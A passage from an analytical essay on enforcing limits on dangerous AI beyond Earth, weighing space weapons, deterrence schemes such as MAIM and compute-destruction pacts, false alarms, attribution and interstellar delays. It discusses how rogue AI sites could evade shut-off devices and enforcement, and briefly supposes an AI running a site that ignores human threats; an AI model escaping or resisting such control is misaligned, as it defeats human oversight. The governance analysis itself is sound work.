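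Founders Pledge adds that the defender has the easier task, because the attacker has to hit Earth while the defender only has to make the asteroid miss. If an asteroid would have passed Earth at half the Moon's distance, making it hit takes a push more than 20 times as large as then making it miss, assuming both sides push at the same moment. If the attackers pushed a year before impact, defenders with the same equipment could still make the asteroid miss by pushing about two and a half weeks before impact, provided that their equipment was already there. After reading these arguments, 80,000 Hours revised the section on asteroid weapons in its space governance profile.

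*Colder Wars* raises the good objection that the attackers could mount lasers on the asteroid and use its rock as armour. They would only have to hold off the defenders until impact, whereas the defenders would have to defeat them.

*Orbital Simulations on Deflecting Near-Earth Objects by Directed Energy* (2016) finds that a 1 MW laser travelling alongside an asteroid could deflect any known threat up to 500 m across within five years. With no more than a few weeks of warning, defenders' only option would be a very large DE-STAR laser array that fires from a distance. A government that built one to protect Earth from asteroids would also own the most powerful weapon described here.

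### Which targets could survive

The table compares the weapons against five targets. The laser is the 10 km array at 0.5 AU, and the asteroid is about 100 m across, which Preston and colleagues equate with a 100-megaton bomb.

| Target | 100-tonne impactor at 30 km/s | Laser | Asteroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat in open space | destroyed if hit | pierced within minutes | can move out of the way |
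| Dome on the Moon or Mars | destroyed if hit | pierced within minutes when in view | destroyed if hit |
| Data centre 200 m underground | probably survives | loses only surface equipment | destroyed by a direct hit |
| Earth | most or all of the energy released high in the air | weakened by air and cloud | a city or region destroyed |
| A million satellites | a few lost, plus debris | destroyed one at a time | useless |

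Habitats are the most vulnerable targets. Designers of orbital settlements usually plan for about 5 tonnes of rock per square metre to protect people from cosmic rays. For a sphere 500 m across, that is about 4 million tonnes, or 40,000 Starship loads. This shielding would stop small fragments but not a 100-tonne impactor. The 10 km array would burn through it in a few minutes, though a spinning habitat would spread some of the heat around its rim.

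Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* (2016) reports astrobiologist Charles Cockell's view that settlements on Mars will be too fragile to start a war until people have made the planet habitable outdoors, because one large hole in a dome could kill thousands. An outside power could use the same fragility to coerce them.

Digging is much cheaper than armour. A tunnel 200 m down has about 500 tonnes of rock above each square metre, a hundred times the shielding of the orbital habitat. An impact of about 10 megatons dug Meteor Crater in Arizona, which is 170 m deep. Scaled down from that, the crater from an 11-kiloton impact on Mars would be roughly 30 to 40 m deep. The shock would reach farther down, but a data centre at 200 m would probably survive. A 100-megaton asteroid impact would dig a crater about 400 m deep and destroy the data centre.

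Earth has the best protection against small impactors. In February 1994 a natural object 7 to 15 m across exploded 20 km above the Pacific with a force of 11 to 110 kilotons. Preston and colleagues judge that the effects on the ground would have been very minor even if it had exploded above a city. A slender tungsten projectile would penetrate much deeper than a rock, but Earth also has thousands of cities and data centres, and few attackers could hit them all.

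A large swarm of satellites is hard to destroy because there are so many of them. A laser that needed one minute for each satellite would take nearly two years to destroy a million. Low orbits weaken this protection, because satellites there follow predictable paths and some share the same track. Preston and colleagues point out that a satellite destroyed in a stable orbit leaves lasting debris in nearby orbits, which could hit other satellites. A swarm spread thinly around the Sun would not have this debris problem.

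### Does the first attacker win?

Most military writers who have studied the question think that space favours attack. In *Offensive Dominance in Space* (Goodman, 2024), a US Space Force major points out that satellites cost more than the means of attacking them. A new GPS satellite costs about $497 million, while equipment costing tens of thousands of dollars can jam its signals over a battlefield. In 2008 the United States destroyed a failed spy satellite worth hundreds of millions of dollars with a missile operation that cost $40 million to $60 million. Cheaper launches and refuelling in orbit will make attackers more mobile, and better tracking will make it harder for defenders to hide.

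Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense*, argues that defenders on Earth usually gain time from fortifications, concealment and nearby supply bases, none of which helps much in orbit. He thinks the best defence is an immediate counterattack, which he calls a "parallel offensive". Preston and colleagues compare weapons in orbit to stone fortifications, because an opponent can predict where they will be and overwhelm them with a concentrated attack.

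These examples are not decisive. The satellite destroyed in 2008 was American, had already failed and could not dodge. GPS jamming affects one region and stops when the jammer is turned off. Goodman also uses "offense dominant" to mean only that attack is easier than usual, not necessarily easier than defence, so his evidence does not establish offence dominance in the stricter sense used here.

The argument that defenders have the advantage starts with geography. Goodman himself accepts that long distances, rough ground and places to hide all help defenders, and a settlement on Mars has all three. Nautilus notes that attackers would have to bring everything they need across tens or hundreds of millions of kilometres, and suggests that interplanetary war would consist mostly of cutting off supplies, bombing cargo ships and jamming radio. The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*, a reply to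 Deudney, adds that settlements in open space could move away from a redirected asteroid and that several independent tracking networks would probably notice the asteroid in time. It also argues that mining probably wouldn't give anyone much practice in steering asteroids, since a factory could go to the asteroid and send home only the refined metal.

Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about distance, warning time and targets. The military writers have in mind thin-skinned satellites in known orbits, a few hundred or thousand kilometres from their attackers, with minutes of warning. Their critics imagine worlds separated by weeks or months of travel, where the targets are planets or ships that can disperse.

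The remaining assumption is that nobody can build a laser array kilometres wide, so every weapon that crosses between planets is slow enough to see coming. If that assumption is wrong, it could reverse the argument from distance. A laser beam arrives at the same moment as the light that would have warned of it, and an array is large, thin and hard to move, so whichever side fired first could disarm the other within minutes. Two settlements with such arrays would each have reason to fire first. The case for a first strike would then depend on whether the other side could retaliate from other sites.

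### What it means for stopping a rogue project

The weapons are poorly suited to enforcement, because the people in a settlement are the easiest to hit and a buried data centre is the hardest. Enforcers could threaten to break the domes, but breaking them, like a total embargo, would endanger everyone who lives there. If an AI system ran the site and did not depend on the residents, the threat might not influence it.

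Most of the options are also too slow, and in the weeks scenario only a laser would be fast enough. A 10 km array near Earth could strike a site on Mars within minutes of an order, whenever the site was in view. It could destroy solar panels, antennas and surface radiators, which might stop an ordinary data centre. But a site that had buried its reactor and stored its waste heat in ice would keep running.

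With five years to act, enforcers could send nuclear warheads, or a series of impactors that dug deeper with each hit. They might also be able to divert an asteroid they had prepared in advance, but keeping asteroids ready as weapons would create the danger Sagan and Ostro described.

If attack turns out to take few resources, enforcers could coerce a settlement, but a settlement that expected coercion would have reason to strike first. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whose theory Goodman applies to space, argued that when offence has the advantage, attacking becomes the best way for a state to protect what it has. The incentive to strike would be greatest while Earth was still building its array, so an array meant to enforce the rules and prevent war could start one. Israel similarly struck Iraq's Osirak reactor before it began operating.

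Even peaceful inspection looks more threatening when attacking is easy. SJ-21, a Chinese satellite launched in 2021, docked with a dead Chinese navigation satellite and towed it to a disposal orbit. Goodman reports that the head of US Space Command listed it among the capabilities that should worry the United States. An inspection craft that came close to a settlement's satellites could tow away a working one, so the settlers might reasonably treat the craft as a weapon.

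If defence turns out to take few resources, nobody needs to strike first, but a rogue site that has dug deep enough can refuse to stop its AI work. Enforcement would then depend on devices and inspectors already inside the site. Governments could try to prevent this by requiring licensed data centres to stand on the surface and by treating any deep excavation as grounds for an inspection. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a partial precedent, because in it the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

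The settlers would be agreeing to stay exposed, while Earth kept the protection of its thick atmosphere. Crawford and Baxter (2015), in *The lethality of interplanetary warfare*, argue that even a settlement's war of independence could threaten humanity's survival, so governments must create political arrangements that protect settlers' liberty without war. Deudney proposes that a consortium of leading states, staffed by their own armed forces, should have sole authority to divert asteroids. If the same body also controlled any large laser array, no single government could use it alone. Settlers on Mars would have little reason to trust the consortium unless they had seats on it and some control over the order to fire.

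## Deterrence when messages take minutes or hours

A weapon that would arrive too late to stop a rogue project might still deter people from starting one, if they expect the harm from the response to outweigh the benefits of success. Between planets, however, threats, warnings, questions and denials all have to cross the same distances as weapons.

### When a threat works

For deterrence to work, somebody has to notice a violation and know who is behind it. Anyone planning a violation has to believe that a response will follow. They also have to expect to fare better if they obey, because a government that punishes people whether or not they obey gives nobody a reason to comply. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique of one plan for AI deterrence, adds that there must be a clear line that nobody can avoid crossing on the way to the forbidden goal.

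In its simplest form, a threat deters if

p × G < q × C

Here p is the planners' own estimate of their chance of success, G is what success is worth to them, C is the harm the response would do them, and q is the chance that it comes. A response depends on several steps, so q can be low even when each step looks likely. If there is a 90% chance that somebody notices, a 90% chance that they identify the right culprit and a 50% chance that governments then act, q is only about 40%.

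This version assumes that the response hurts the planners whether or not they succeed. If success puts them beyond punishment, the response counts only when they fail:

p × G < (1 − p) × q × C

Suppose the planners value success ten times as much as they fear the response. A certain response would deter them only if they put their chance of success below about 9%. If q is 40%, the threshold falls to about 4%, and people who start ambitious projects rarely rate their chances that low. A government that thinks a rival is about to win has even more reason to take the risk, because it expects disaster if it holds back.

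Enforcers can also make the project more likely to fail, which lowers p. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, as opposed to deterrence by punishment. MIRI notes that denial is often more stable and less likely to escalate, but that it may not deter unless it makes failure nearly certain. The response must also arrive before breakout, so enforcers can rely on denial only when the timing condition holds.

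### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known plan for deterring dangerous AI relies mainly on denial. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War. They expect that if a state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals will respond with preventive sabotage, and they want governments to turn that into a stable system. It is a detailed version of the Threat of Sabotage that Barnett and Scher describe.

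The attacks would escalate in steps, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities, so that the other side could back down at any point. The main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems do AI research without people.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the threat is realistic because frontier data centres are too large and too hot to hide underground easily, and because powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Iranian drones damaged some Amazon data centres in March 2026, according to Fortune's *Data centers*, but that attack was part of a wider conflict and shows little about whether one nuclear power would bomb another's computers in peacetime.

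Critics doubt that the red line is clear enough. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* contrasts MAIM with MAD, where a nuclear attack is an obvious line. MIRI warns that a state could approach automated research in steps too small to justify an attack, and that a recursion might finish before anyone responded. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years. They add that a vague line can deter, since American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals do not seem eager to test that threshold. Their reply on timing holds if a recursion takes months, but not if it takes weeks.

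Sabotage may also be too weak. Stuxnet, the software that attacked Iran's uranium plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, and AI developers can restart a corrupted training run from a saved copy. In the simulated crises that MIRI's author has watched, which he admits are a small sample, American and Chinese sabotage often slowed both sides but never stopped either. He would rather draw the line earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of chips, which outsiders can monitor.

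Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND point out that a state loses about as much by halting a project as by having it sabotaged, since the programme ends either way. This means C in the inequality is close to zero. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state that raced on would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. This is a good argument that deterrence can delay projects, but a weaker one that it can prevent them. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to hold off destabilising projects "for some years" until states can agree on something more stable.

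Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60% chance that China would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The probability of all three is about 25%. The inputs are personal judgements, but they show how quickly the combined probability falls when the argument needs every step to hold.

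According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), better chips and algorithms are likely to make even successful AI deterrence temporary. Deterrence also works only if the important players already believe the threat, and there may always be someone who hasn't heard about it.

### Data centres within a rival's reach

*AI 2040* proposes strengthening the threat by moving the targets. As Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Each side's chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other. If either side broke the agreement, its rival would stop sending the messages and destroy the violator's data centres. The plan calls this Mutually Assured Compute Destruction.

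The threat has to be very strong because Plan A lets the world's stock of chips grow about 10,000-fold by 2040 while limiting software. If the agreement collapsed, all those chips could run forbidden software at once. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in chips makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year before the agreement would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

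Forethought sympathises with Plan A but doubts that the threat would work. Enforcers might need days to detect a violation, by which time the violator could have disabled the shutdown devices or sent troops to guard the buildings. Above all, the victim might not strike. If the United States cheated, China could either destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or keep its own and join the race. The fear of retaliation that prevents nuclear war would then protect the cheater. A thorough strike would also have to hit chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

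In an exchange with the AI Futures Project, one critic objected that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before the strikes begin. Radar can detect a missile launch, he wrote, but the warning of an AI breakout might be a judgment by experts who often disagree. A state that depended less on chips than its rival might trigger the destruction to gain an advantage. The forecasters replied that even their loose arrangement would be much better than none, and invited better designs.

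### What distance takes away, and what it adds

Both plans assume that rivals can watch each other's projects and reach them quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja rely at first on espionage, which is easier against a large company with lax security than against a few hundred settlers who all know one another. Live hacking would be slow, because an intruder on Earth might have to wait 45 minutes to see the result of each command on Mars. But Stuxnet worked without a live connection, and software already inside the settlement's computers could do the same.

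Between planets, the sequence of escalating attacks loses its middle steps. Governments could send hostile software to a site on Mars, or refuse to renew its chips' licences, within minutes, but their next option, a strike or a landing, would take months. They could fill part of this gap by launching early and negotiating during the flight, since a strike craft can still turn aside ten days before it arrives. An eleven-week flight would work as a slow ultimatum, but only when a launch window is open.

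Only people already on Mars can reach a data centre there. If the United States and China both had bases on the planet, each could build its data centre beside the other's base, where the other could reach it. Alternatively, the settlers could keep their large computers in Earth orbit and use them by radio. Most research could be done with a wait of 6 to 45 minutes for each answer, and the few computers that control air and power could stay on Mars.

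"Continue" messages would still work, since they cross the solar system in hours. But messages can disable only chips that still respond to them, and Plan A includes bombs for chips that don't.

Both plans also depend on each side having something to lose, but a young settlement could do very little to Earth's data centres. Earth could in principle make some of its own chips require messages from Mars to keep running, which would give the settlers a veto without giving them weapons. A large country seems unlikely to grant that power to a few hundred people.

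Distance also makes deterrence easier in some ways. A company on Earth that loses its chips can buy more, while a settlement may have to wait more than two years for the next delivery, so one act of sabotage would do far more damage. Delaney suggests building data centres in remote places, away from critical civilian and military infrastructure, because sabotage there would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. A data centre on a satellite has no one aboard, so a threat to disable it is easier to believe than a threat to bomb a building in Virginia. On Mars this advantage disappears if the same reactor powers the chips and the air supply.

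The backers of a project on Mars would probably live on Earth, at least for the first decades. The company that owned the site would have factories and bank accounts there, and the Outer Space Treaty makes a government answerable for what its companies do in space. Governments could threaten those backers within hours, however far away the computers were. Such threats work until the people or AI systems at the site stop caring what happens to their backers.

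### No hotline to Mars

During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following year, the two governments set up a direct teleprinter link, the "hotline". A signal takes at most 45 minutes to travel to Mars and back, so Earth and Mars could communicate much faster than Washington and Moscow did in 1962.

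Message delay is dangerous only when weapons move faster than messages. Pimpale estimates in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that missiles from a submarine near the coast can hit inland targets in under 10 minutes, while leaders need at least 15 to assess an attack and order a response. A strike craft from Earth would take about 78 days to reach Mars, which is enough time for about 2,500 questions and answers between the planets.

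Weapons stationed near the site remove that margin. If Mars is 20 light-minutes away and a seal on a data centre there breaks at noon, Earth learns of it at 12:20 and sends a question ten minutes later, which arrives at 12:50. If the settlers take ten minutes to reply, Earth has their answer at 13:20, and its order reaches Mars at 13:40. An armed craft in low orbit could have destroyed the data centre by then. If the United States and China each had such a craft above Mars, their commanders might have to decide whether the other's approach was an attack before their governments knew about it.

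Like resident inspectors, these commanders or their machines would need some authority of their own. The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* discusses this for military satellites, which might have only seconds to dodge an approaching craft. It recommends that the US Space Force define in advance when a satellite may act alone and who is responsible for mistakes, build those limits into the hardware, and keep a tamper-proof record of each decision for commanders to audit. The article attributes the problem to the speed of light, but a signal from the satellite in its example reaches the ground in about an eighth of a second. The real obstacles there are jamming and a slow chain of command, though at Mars the light delay is a real obstacle too.

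Recording a machine's decisions helps people correct its rules afterwards, but doesn't help a settlement it has already attacked by mistake. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation, because governments might hesitate. Like the nightwatchman, this would require more trustworthy AI than anyone can yet build. A simple switch that cuts power when chips go missing needs no advanced AI, but a faulty sensor could also trigger it.

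### More room for false alarms

In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported five missiles heading from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. In January 1995 Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible submarine missile, and officers brought President Boris Yeltsin the case used to authorise a nuclear launch. Norway had told Moscow about the flight weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

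Monitoring AI off Earth would probably produce many false alarms, because violations should be rare and equipment often fails. Suppose that in a given year one site in 100 breaks the rules, monitors catch 95% of violations, and 5% of honest sites set off an alarm. Only about one alarm in six would then be real.

False alarms also weaken the threat itself. If f is the chance that an obedient site suffers the response anyway, the condition becomes

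p × G < [(1 − p) × q − f] × C

When p is small, a response that hits 40% of violators and 10% of obedient sites deters only about as well as one that hits 30% of violators and no obedient sites. If obedient sites were hit as often as violators, the settlers would gain nothing by obeying.

The best protection against a false alarm is to ask questions before acting. If breakout takes weeks, there is time to do this, since twenty questions to Mars would take at most 15 hours, less than 2% of the breakout time. But if an intelligence explosion could finish in 15 hours, as Forethought fears for 2040, those questions would use up all the available time, and enforcers could ask a site near Neptune only one. Keeping the number of chips low would slow breakout and so give enforcers more time to check alarms.

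### Finding out who did it

A threat of punishment deters attackers only if the victim can identify them. *Colder Wars* argues that mutually assured destruction worked partly because nuclear weapons are traceable. Satellites can track a missile back to its launch site, and the mix of isotopes in the fallout points to the country that made the bomb. An asteroid or comet leaves no such evidence. If a solar system were hit by an object from its own Kuiper belt, the victims could analyse the debris and learn only that it was local. Attackers might also steal an object from a second star system and throw it at a third, so that the victims would retaliate against the wrong system.

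*Colder Wars* considers rival star systems. Within one solar system, victims would have more evidence of who attacked them. Moving an icy body 100 m across from a circular orbit at 40 AU onto a path that crosses Earth's orbit means changing its speed by about 3.7 km/s. Even a perfect engine would need about 170 MW for a year. The body would then take 46 years to fall inwards on the slowest path. If it did not steer on the way, astronomers could trace its course back to the place and time of the push, and governments could check whose ships had been there. The essay notes that telescopes could spot a craft like the Space Shuttle manoeuvring as far away as the asteroid belt.

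This reply depends on good records of which ships went where. An engine giving off 170 MW of heat at 40 AU is only a little brighter than the faintest site JWST could detect there, so a survey of the whole sky would miss it and investigators would have to rely on the records. These are easy to keep while every ship leaves from Earth. Once settlements launch ships from several worlds, someone who wanted Earth and Mars to fight could use gaps in the records as cover.

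Rogue computing sites raise the same problem. Enforcers must locate a site to stop it, but to punish its owners they must also know who the owners are. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that saboteurs, by contrast, can deter a developer anonymously, because the developer fears losing the project no matter who destroys it. If enforcers reached a hidden site, the serial numbers on its chips could lead them to the buyer, much as isotopes can lead to the maker of a nuclear bomb. But the buyer could claim the chips were stolen, and a settlement that made its own chips would leave no such trail.

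### From the Moon outwards

On the Moon, deterrence could work almost as it does on Earth. The United States and China both plan bases near the lunar south pole, so each could watch the other's data centres and build its own within the other's reach. The two governments could talk as easily as they do now, and everything that a rule-breaking government values would still be on Earth. MAIM's weaknesses would remain, including the vague red line and the temptation to join the race instead of striking.

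Deterrence is probably possible on Mars too, on two conditions. The first is a working shut-off device. If planners put their chance of defeating it at 5% and regard punishment after a failure as certain, that chance is below the 9% threshold in the earlier example. Without a device, their chance of success in the weeks scenario is their chance of solving the technical problem, which a confident team might put at half or more.

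The other condition is that someone important to the project still depends on Earth. As that dependence fades, Earth has to offer more in return for restraint. It could supply chips and medicines, give settlers access to models running in data centres on Earth, and promise not to attack a settlement that lets inspectors in. MIRI wants researchers to study deterrence that combines threats with inducements and credible promises to share the benefits of AI. A promise made from another planet is hard to enforce, so the settlers might reasonably want some of the benefits in advance.

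Known settlements around Jupiter could live under the same arrangement, but a strike from Earth would be a credible threat only against slow projects. In the Kuiper belt, the threat fails at an earlier stage, because enforcers would probably not notice a small hidden site. If the planners think there is a 10% chance of discovery within five years, q can't exceed 10%, and people who value success ten times as much as they fear punishment would go ahead if they thought their chance of success was above about 1%. No strike could reach them in time, so enforcers could threaten only those who sent the ship, and only if the senders had stayed behind and someone could prove what it carried.

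## Why the same tools fail between stars

In the Kuiper belt, enforcers could at least threaten the people on Earth who had sent a ship. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, is about 6,700 times as far away as the icy bodies at 40 AU. Nobody is about to settle it. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (Stone, 2025) cites forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus that give a 25% chance of an interstellar mission by 2116 and a median date of 2248. A regime lasting a few decades would be over by then, but a permanent ban like the one in the American bill might have to cover colonies around other stars.

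### A violation at Proxima Centauri

If a colony at Proxima Centauri started a rogue project, telescopes near Earth could not detect the heat of its computers. The news would have to come from an instrument or informant at the colony, and it would take 4.24 years to arrive. A ship that left at once would need another 21 years at a fifth of the speed of light (0.2c), or 42 years at 0.1c. The response would therefore take 25 to 47 years, even if detecting the project and deciding what to do took no time.

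For a colony d light-years away and a ship that travels at a fraction β of the speed of light, the response time in years is

d + d/β

| Response from Earth | Travel time | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Ship at 0.1c | 42.4 years | 46.6 years |
| Ship at 0.2c | 21.2 years | 25.4 years |
| Ship at 0.5c | 8.5 years | 12.7 years |
| Ship at 0.9c | 4.7 years | 9.0 years |
| Ship at 0.99c | 4.3 years | 8.5 years |
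| Order sent by radio or laser | 4.24 years | 8.5 years |

In the weeks scenario, the project finishes more than four years before Earth hears that it has begun, and in the months scenario, three and a half years before. In the years scenario, the news reaches Earth nine months before the project finishes, but an order sent back the same day would still arrive three and a half years too late.

Engineers are a long way from any of these speeds. The Breakthrough Starshot project proposed using a laser to push probes weighing a few grams to 0.2c, but they would fly past the star without stopping. A 1,000-tonne ship at that speed would have about 1.9 × 10^21 joules of kinetic energy, three times what humanity uses in a year, and would have to shed all of it to land anyone.

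Even if engineers solved these problems, the enforcers would arrive too late. A ship that accelerated at 1 g for half the journey and braked at 1 g for the other half would take 5.9 years, so the total response time would be about ten years, including the time the news takes to arrive. The crew of a ship travelling at 0.99c would age only seven months, but the rogue project would have 4.3 years to work during the trip. The total can't be less than 8.5 years, because neither the news nor the ship can travel faster than light.

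A very slow project might leave Earth enough time to stop it. Plan A's hidden project, for example, would need more than a decade. If detection and decision took a year, an order from Earth would reach a shut-off device at Proxima nine and a half years after the project began. The order would work only if the colonists had left the device alone all that time.

Earth could also send patrols on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for news. If a project takes five weeks, and detecting the violation and deciding what to do takes two, a patrol would have to arrive at least every three weeks. Earth would need to send about 17 ships a year, and at 0.2c about 370 would be on their way at any time. Keeping one patrol at Proxima permanently would be far cheaper, but then Earth would no longer be doing the enforcing.

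### Police, courts and slow mail

Torres, who compared distant governments to police who turn up three weeks after a robbery, gives a more distant example in Nautilus, the star Gliese 581, which is 20.4 light-years away. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years to get there, and a message confirming its arrival would take another 20, so a government on Earth would wait about a century to learn that its officers had landed.

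Torres builds on the 17th-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people escape constant fear of one another by accepting a ruler, the Leviathan, with a monopoly on force. No ruler can hold such a monopoly if police and courts cannot act in time. Torres therefore expects settled star systems to remain in the security dilemma. He also expects evolution and technology to change the settlers so much that they would struggle to understand each other's intentions.

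Ćirković replies in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that Torres treats very different distances as if they were the same. He argues that delays of minutes or hours within the solar system are trivial, and that delays of years or decades to nearby stars are comparable to those of ancient empires, especially if people come to live much longer. In his view, only delays of thousands of years or more could have the consequences Torres describes.

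Empires are a fair comparison for some kinds of government between stars. Spain ruled the Philippines for more than three centuries, although a governor in Manila might wait two years or more for an answer from Madrid. Because of the delay, colonial officials could suspend a royal order that did not suit local conditions, using the formula "I obey but do not comply". This discretion does no lasting harm when the order concerns taxes, which a later governor can collect, but a ban on dangerous AI fails the first time a colony sets it aside and builds the system.

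Ćirković also calls interstellar warfare an "oxymoron". Defenders would have an advantage of orders of magnitude in reconnaissance, logistics and concentrating their forces. Plunder would not be worthwhile, because defenders could destroy whatever the attackers wanted, and the galaxy has billions of undefended stars. If this is right, there is less reason to share Torres's fear of endless war, but Earth also could not use force to make a colony around another star shut down a data centre.

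The two also disagree about whether such power would be desirable. Ćirković thinks that the worst crimes in history came from attempts to impose uniformity, and finds it repugnant to restrict settlers' freedoms to prevent conflict. A regime that limited only AI would restrict them much less than Torres's Leviathan would. But enforcing even that limit from another star would require lasting power over people who had no practical way to appeal.

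### What law and precedent would allow

In *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, Jacob Haqq-Misra of the Blue Marble Space Institute of Science asks how much authority a state could keep over a mission to another star. He suggests judging any scheme for such authority against three constraints: the Outer Space Treaty, the record of earlier international agreements and the physical demands of living in space. He uses these constraints to compare schemes, and a good scheme need not satisfy all of them.

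The treaty applies at any distance. A government would remain responsible for a company's colony at Proxima and would keep jurisdiction over the ship it had registered. But Haqq-Misra points out that nobody has settled what "continuing supervision" means on a long mission, particularly when a company uses technology that few governments have. The treaty provides for inspection visits but not remote monitoring. He also doubts that states could send anyone between stars. If inspectors announced their visit as they left Earth at 0.2c, the colony would have 17 years' notice.

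Based on the history of other agreements, Haqq-Misra expects that leading spacefaring states will oppose new international bodies with power over them, that some will refuse any duty to share resources, and that new space treaties will attract too few of the states that matter. The United States has stayed out of the Law of the Sea Convention, partly because it created an authority to govern seabed mining. The 1979 Moon Agreement had 17 members when he wrote in 2023, and none of them could launch a spacecraft.

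An AI restraint regime would need a new treaty and a body with powers of inspection, so by this reasoning it would run into trouble before any ship left Earth. Haqq-Misra calls these expectations a working hypothesis, and arms control is a counterexample. Nearly every state has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspectors. Governments might accept a similar treaty on AI if they feared it as much as they fear the spread of nuclear weapons. Their agreement would cover the launch of a colony ship, but a later generation of colonists might not feel bound by it.

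The physical constraints weaken Earth's control further. Ships can resupply a settlement on Mars, but Haqq-Misra notes that an interstellar mission must be self-sufficient. A spare part sent to Proxima at 0.2c would arrive 25 years after the request. To survive there, a colony would have to make its own chips or manage without new ones, so an embargo would not block anything it needed. Haqq-Misra concludes that the communication delay may make some local autonomy unavoidable.

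### Deterrence between civilisations

Threats might seem to suit such distances better, since deterrence can work without anyone having to arrive in time. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, examined whether one civilisation would destroy another before it became dangerous. He says the same reasoning also applies to colonies and their home worlds.

The fear behind such an attack is rational, because any ship fast enough to travel between stars is also a weapon. At 0.1c, one tonne of spacecraft carries the energy of 107 megatons of TNT, about twice that of the largest bomb ever exploded. Korhonen estimates that a probe like Daedalus, a fusion-powered craft designed in Britain in the 1970s, would hit a planet at 0.12c with the energy of about 145,000 megatons. Sensors as good as those of the Hubble Space Telescope might detect it 12 to 24 hours before impact.

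American planners once faced a similar temptation. In 1954 a study group for the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed provoking a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the United States. The advocates of restraint won the argument, partly because some Soviet bombs would have got through. Korhonen argues that an interstellar attacker would face greater uncertainty. It would have to find all the important targets, hit them hard enough, destroy the victim's ability to retaliate for good, and be sure that no third civilisation would respond. The chance that the attacker suffers retaliation is

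P = 1 − (P_found × P_hit × P_destroyed × P_no third party)

An attacker who was 95% sure of each condition would still face an 18.5% chance of retaliation, and one who was 90% sure would face a 34% chance. Korhonen compares this with nuclear deterrence, where he suggests that threatening to destroy 1% to 10% of a country may be enough to prevent an attack.

Governments on Earth that wanted to bomb a rogue colony would have to accept some risk that a surviving ship or habitat would strike back at Earth. Their information about the colony would be more than 25 years old when a weapon traveling at 0.2c arrived. The threat of retaliation would therefore protect an established colony from Earth while it broke the rules in its own system.

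Earth's own threat of punishment would do little to deter a rogue project. Someone who started one at 40 would be 65 when a ship from Earth arrived at 0.2c, or 87 if it travelled at 0.1c. Governments could still punish the colony's descendants, but the project's planners might not care, and few people would think it just.

Korhonen's calculation gives Earth much less reason not to attack a young colony. If the colonists all lived at one base and had no ship, Earth could be nearly certain of destroying their ability to retaliate, and there would be no third civilisation to worry about. The calculation also treats the four conditions as independent, although good intelligence would make several of them more likely at once.

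Torres doubts that deterrence could work between stars, because in a galaxy with billions of species a victim could not tell who had attacked, though the culprit would be obvious if there were only Earth and one colony. Korhonen argues that slow weapons make deterrence less prone to accidental launches, because an attack takes decades to arrive and neither side needs to keep its forces on alert.

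### Punishment and bargains that arrive late

Forethought's August 2026 essay points out that even if a punishment would eventually work, somebody has to be willing to carry it out. If an aggressor conquered a galaxy that others had already settled, neighbouring galaxies might need millions of years to learn of it and prepare a response. Each would prefer to spend its resources on its own defences and leave punishing the aggressor to someone else.

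Only Earth could enforce restraint at Proxima, so its governments could not rely on a neighbour to do it, but they could put it off for the next generation. Voters would pay for a fleet that arrived decades later, after the AI project it was sent to stop had succeeded or failed. The fleet would seem unnecessary if the project had failed and would probably be useless if it had succeeded.

The same delay affects bargains. In Forethought's example, a partner on Earth and one in the Andromeda galaxy run computations for each other. If the one in Andromeda cheated, the one on Earth would keep his side of the bargain for about two million years before he found out.

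A colony four light-years away would cheat its partner for much less time. Suppose Earth sends Proxima a steady supply of scientific results and software as long as the colony obeys the AI rule. If the colony starts to cheat, Earth finds out 4.24 years later and stops sending, but what it has already sent keeps arriving for another 4.24 years. The colony gets about eight and a half years of unearned benefits.

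If Earth's help is worth b a year to the colonists, cheating is worth g a year, and they discount the future at a rate r, they do better to obey when

g < b × e^(−rT)

where T is the round-trip time for signals. At a discount rate of 5% a year, Earth's help to Proxima would have to be worth about one and a half times as much as cheating. For a colony at Gliese 581 it would have to be worth nearly eight times as much, while within the solar system the delay makes almost no difference. So rewards could still influence a colony at the nearest star if the gains from cheating were modest. They would do little if the colonists expected a superintelligence to give them everything Earth could send and more.

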